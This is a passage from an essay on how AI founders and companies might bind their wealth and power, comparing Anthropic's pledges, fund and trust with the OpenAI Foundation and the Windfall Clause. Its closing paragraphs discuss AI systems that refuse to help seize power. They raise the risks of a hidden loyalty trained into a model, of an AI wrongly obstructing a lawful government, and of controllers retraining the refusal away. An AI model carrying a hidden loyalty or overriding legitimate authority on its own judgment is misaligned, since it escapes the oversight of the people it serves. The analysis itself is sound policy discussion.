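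Freedom also affects survival. People who can't object to how a ruler treats them can't protect themselves if he gets bored with them or his successor doesn't care about them. They could lose everything even after a century of comfort.

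## Can the powerful bind themselves while they still want to be good?

An owner who suspects that his conscience will weaken could give up the power to change course before it does. Economists call an arrangement that does this a commitment device, and people who expect to be tempted sometimes use one. The standard example is Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. A landlord who thinks he may one day want to replace his tenants with sheep could grant them fifty-year leases. If a court will enforce the leases, he cannot evict the tenants early, even if he has convinced himself that it would be right.

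Some people do choose to bind themselves. Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin (2006) worked with a Philippine bank that offered customers an account they could not draw on until they reached a date or savings goal they chose. It paid no extra interest, yet 28% accepted. After a year, savings had grown by 81 percentage points more in the group offered the account than in a comparison group. But most customers declined the account, even though they would have been locking up money for their own benefit.

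### Why a lease tells tenants more than a speech

Landlords who grant binding leases should be more likely to mean what they say about their duty to their people than landlords who only make speeches, because a lease costs less to a landlord who expects to keep his tenants anyway. Suppose sheep would bring a landlord £100 more than his tenants do. A lease costs him £10 on average if he thinks there is a 10% chance that he will ever give in and evict them, and £80 if he thinks the chance is 80%. A speech costs him nothing in either case. David Stewart of Garth, who had urged other Highland landlords to keep their people, refused to give his own tenants leases.

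A landlord may grant a lease because he fears his tenants or because they have paid for it, so a lease isn't proof of conscience. A donor who refuses to be bound may honestly think he will know more in ten years about which gifts do good. But he can put off that choice and still give up the money, by moving it to a charity that lets him advise on its use but not take it back. Expecting to learn more therefore doesn't explain why a donor would keep the right to cancel the gift altogether.

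### How hard the AI pledges are to undo

The founders of AI companies have made some of the largest philanthropic promises in history, and some of these would be much easier to go back on than others.

The seven founders of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares in the company. The pledged shares were worth $112 billion at the $83 a share Anthropic charged when it went public in November 2026. The company's securities filing called the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent and left the timing, amounts and recipients open, which makes them about as binding as the Giving Pledge. The founders can't have given much away yet because, according to Canelakes, they face restrictions on their shares for up to a year after the company went public. If they keep their word, they will have about $28 billion left between them at $83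 a share, or $4 billion each.

Anthropic's founders can also give away their money without giving up control. A company that they own together holds a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters. Each founder keeps a say in how that company votes as long as he or she holds at least 2% of the ordinary shares he or she had at the flotation (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). A founder could therefore give away 98% of those shares and still help cast the controlling vote. The founders may also name successors in a confidential, ranked list (Dina, 2026, *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*).

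Founders who worry about the dangers of AI have a reasonable case for keeping control of the company rather than handing it to shareholders who care only about profit. But an owner who simply liked being in charge would find the same argument convincing.

Anthropic has also limited its founders' power by having an outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elect a majority of the board. Anthropic pointed out in *The Long Term Benefit Trust* that normally only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors, which pushes directors to put stockholders' money first. The trust has no financial interest in the company, and its right to choose directors does not expire, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Its weak point may be the agreement that governs it. That agreement was not public in early October, when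 loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, supposed that it let some large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust.

Anthropic has separately put 846.8 million non-voting shares, about 5% of its stock, into the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. They were worth about $74 billion on 23 November. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half above a set baseline. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) rules out using these shares for lobbying or political giving, and suggests that the fund might directly pay groups such as workers harmed by AI.

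The fund is harder to abandon than the founders' pledge because the shares have already moved, though only to a company that Anthropic wholly owns. Unlike a private foundation, the fund does not have to pay out a minimum each year or publish its tax returns. Anthropic says it chose the structure for flexibility and will report on what the fund does. Sarah Wolfolds, who studies nonprofits at Cornell, described the trade-off in AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) as "decision-making stays with the company and transparency is voluntary". By late November Anthropic had not announced when the fund would start paying out.

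The OpenAI Foundation is a stronger commitment, at least on paper. It is a nonprofit that holds about 26% of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and can appoint the company's board (Olson, 2026, *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*). Charity law forbids it to hand its assets to private owners, and state attorneys general can take it to court. At the end of 2025, its holdings in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion, which made it the largest American charity by assets (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*).

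In 2025 the foundation gave away about $41 million, roughly one dollar for every $4,000 it held at the end of the year. That ratio is a little unfair, since the foundation had held its stake in this form only since October. It has since sped up, approving $1 billion in grants over eight months and paying out several hundred million, according to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026).

The foundation's control over the company is weaker than it looks, because much the same people sit on both boards. Bret Taylor chairs both, and two bank chief executives joined both in July 2026 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). OpenAI may go public in 2027, and its directors would then have to satisfy public shareholders as well as pursue the foundation's mission.

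The firmest commitment came from two investors rather than from the founders of AI companies. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna invested early in Anthropic. In 2025 they moved their stake to a nonprofit so that they would not profit from it personally, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). They did this before Anthropic went public, when they could not know how much they were giving up.

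| Commitment | Size | Who could go back on it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic founders' pledge | $112 billion at the flotation price | Each founder, at any time |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | About $74 billion in late November 2026 | Probably Anthropic, which owns the fund |
| OpenAI Foundation | About $167 billion at the end of 2025 | Its board could delay or redirect grants, but not pay the money to private owners |
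| Moskovitz and Tuna's Anthropic stake | Not public | The couple could not take it back, though they may influence how the nonprofit uses it |

### OpenAI's profit cap and the Windfall Clause

OpenAI had once promised more. When it began taking money from investors in 2019, it limited what they could earn. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. If a $10 million investment turned out to be worth $5 billion, the investor would get $1 billion and the nonprofit would get the other $4 billion.

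The cap was written into contracts, so it was much firmer than a pledge letter, but it lasted six years. By 2025 OpenAI needed tens of billions of dollars, and investors wanted ordinary shares with no limit on their value. In October OpenAI replaced the capped stakes with ordinary shares and gave the nonprofit its 26%, along with rights to more shares if the company's value rises far enough. The new terms may be better for the nonprofit if OpenAI does moderately well. They are probably much worse if it becomes enormously profitable, which is the case the cap was meant for.

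OpenAI had to satisfy the attorneys general of California and Delaware before it could make the change. After talking to them, it dropped an earlier plan to end the nonprofit's control. It kept that part of its promise, which the officials had insisted on, but it still removed the cap, and the people who might have benefited from the cap had no say.

In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford proposed a more general commitment, the Windfall Clause. An AI company that signed it would have to give away part of its profits if they became vast compared with the world economy. In one illustrative schedule, a company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1% of output, 20% on profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that. With world output at $115 trillion, a company that made $2.3 trillion in a year would owe about $240 billion.

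The proposal relies on companies signing while they still think such profits unlikely. Signing then costs them very little and earns some goodwill, but it becomes expensive once the profits are in sight. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, so its profits were still far below the $115 billion at which it would owe anything. But its revenue had been only $1.2 billion in the same months of 2025, so signing may not stay cheap for long.

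No AI company has publicly adopted the clause. Anthropic's fund resembles it, since the gift can grow as the company's value rises. The main difference is that Anthropic's board decides each time whether to add the extra shares, while the clause would require the board to add them.

### Obligation and the mob

The donors have given several reasons for sharing their wealth. In a January 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that people who grow rich from AI have a responsibility to deal with its economic consequences. We would expect someone who wants to see himself as good to appeal to duty, but people who care only about their reputation do so too.

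In the same essay, Amodei urged billionaires to support higher taxes on AI wealth. He offered what he called "a pragmatic argument", that if they did not support a good version of such a tax, they would get "a bad version designed by a mob". This appeal to fear suggests he doubted that duty alone would persuade other billionaires. It doesn't show that he himself gives out of fear, because people choose arguments to suit their audience.

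Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* reports that others in the industry were also anxious to prevent a revolt. OpenAI warned in a policy paper that AI could concentrate wealth and power, and its foundation committed $250 million to helping workers and communities through the disruption. Pillai (2026), in *The Fine Print of AI Philanthropy*, sees such gifts as reputation management by companies that expect many people to hate them.

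The motive matters because a donor who gives out of fear stops when the danger passes. If AI left voters and crowds without leverage, the pragmatic argument for giving would fail, and only the appeal to duty would remain. A binding commitment could help because it would hold even after the fear that produced it had gone.

### Who would enforce the promise?

Every commitment in the table needs somebody who can say no to a powerful person, just as Odysseus needed sailors who would ignore him when he begged to be untied. The OpenAI Foundation is bound to charity because an attorney general could sue and a judge would rule. Anthropic's trust can choose directors because a court would make the company accept them. In Acemoglu and Robinson's account, elites gave the poor the vote because the poor would not have believed a mere promise to share. But even the vote binds a government only if officials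 and soldiers obey the winner of an election.

AI may weaken the institutions that enforce commitments by replacing the people who staff them. A commitment is of little use to dependants if it fails at the same time as their leverage. A company would have to be far more powerful than any today to ignore a judge, but its owners wouldn't need to defy the courts if they could get the rules changed, as OpenAI did with its profit cap.

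One answer is to spread ownership early, while the law still works. When OpenAI filed to go public in June 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, argued that AI should be broadly distributed rather than left to a few companies or governments, according to Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026). OpenAI has also proposed a public wealth fund. If most families owned part of the AI economy, they would not have to rely on anyone's generosity, and millions of people, including judges and army officers, would have a reason to defend property rights.

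The proposals so far are small, or leave control with those who already have it. Elon Musk promised every American child one share in SpaceX. Pillai values this at about $10 billion, or roughly $140 a child. Ownership may also bring income without influence. Anthropic warned buyers of its public shares that they generally can't affect the outcome of any vote. Shareholders also depend on the courts as much as the recipients of a pledge do.

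Donors could instead give irrevocably now. Nobody can take back a vaccination, and neither friends nor a flattering AI can talk a donor out of a gift he has already made. Chuck Feeney and the Moskovitzes show that rich people can do this. But giving well is hard to do quickly. Pollard describes how GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor households, has had to build up a supply of cheap mobile phones so that many more people can receive payments. Donors who give early also lose any later growth in their shares, and saving a child's life in 2027 does not protect her from whoever controls AI in 2060.

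The remaining proposal is to build AI systems that refuse to help anyone seize power, including the company that made them. Under Anthropic's published constitution, Claude should refuse such requests even from Anthropic, much as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. This proposal addresses the difficulty most directly because it doesn't rely on human enforcers keeping their leverage. In Emerson's terms, the ruler would still depend on something that could withhold its help.

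Training AI systems to refuse to help anyone seize power would work only if the systems really did refuse and outsiders could check that nobody had given them a hidden loyalty. An AI might also misjudge who is seizing power and obstruct a lawful government. Whoever controls the training can later try to remove the refusal or train a more obedient system. To prevent that, a company would have to give other people the power to inspect its models and block changes to them, and do so while it still needed their cooperation.
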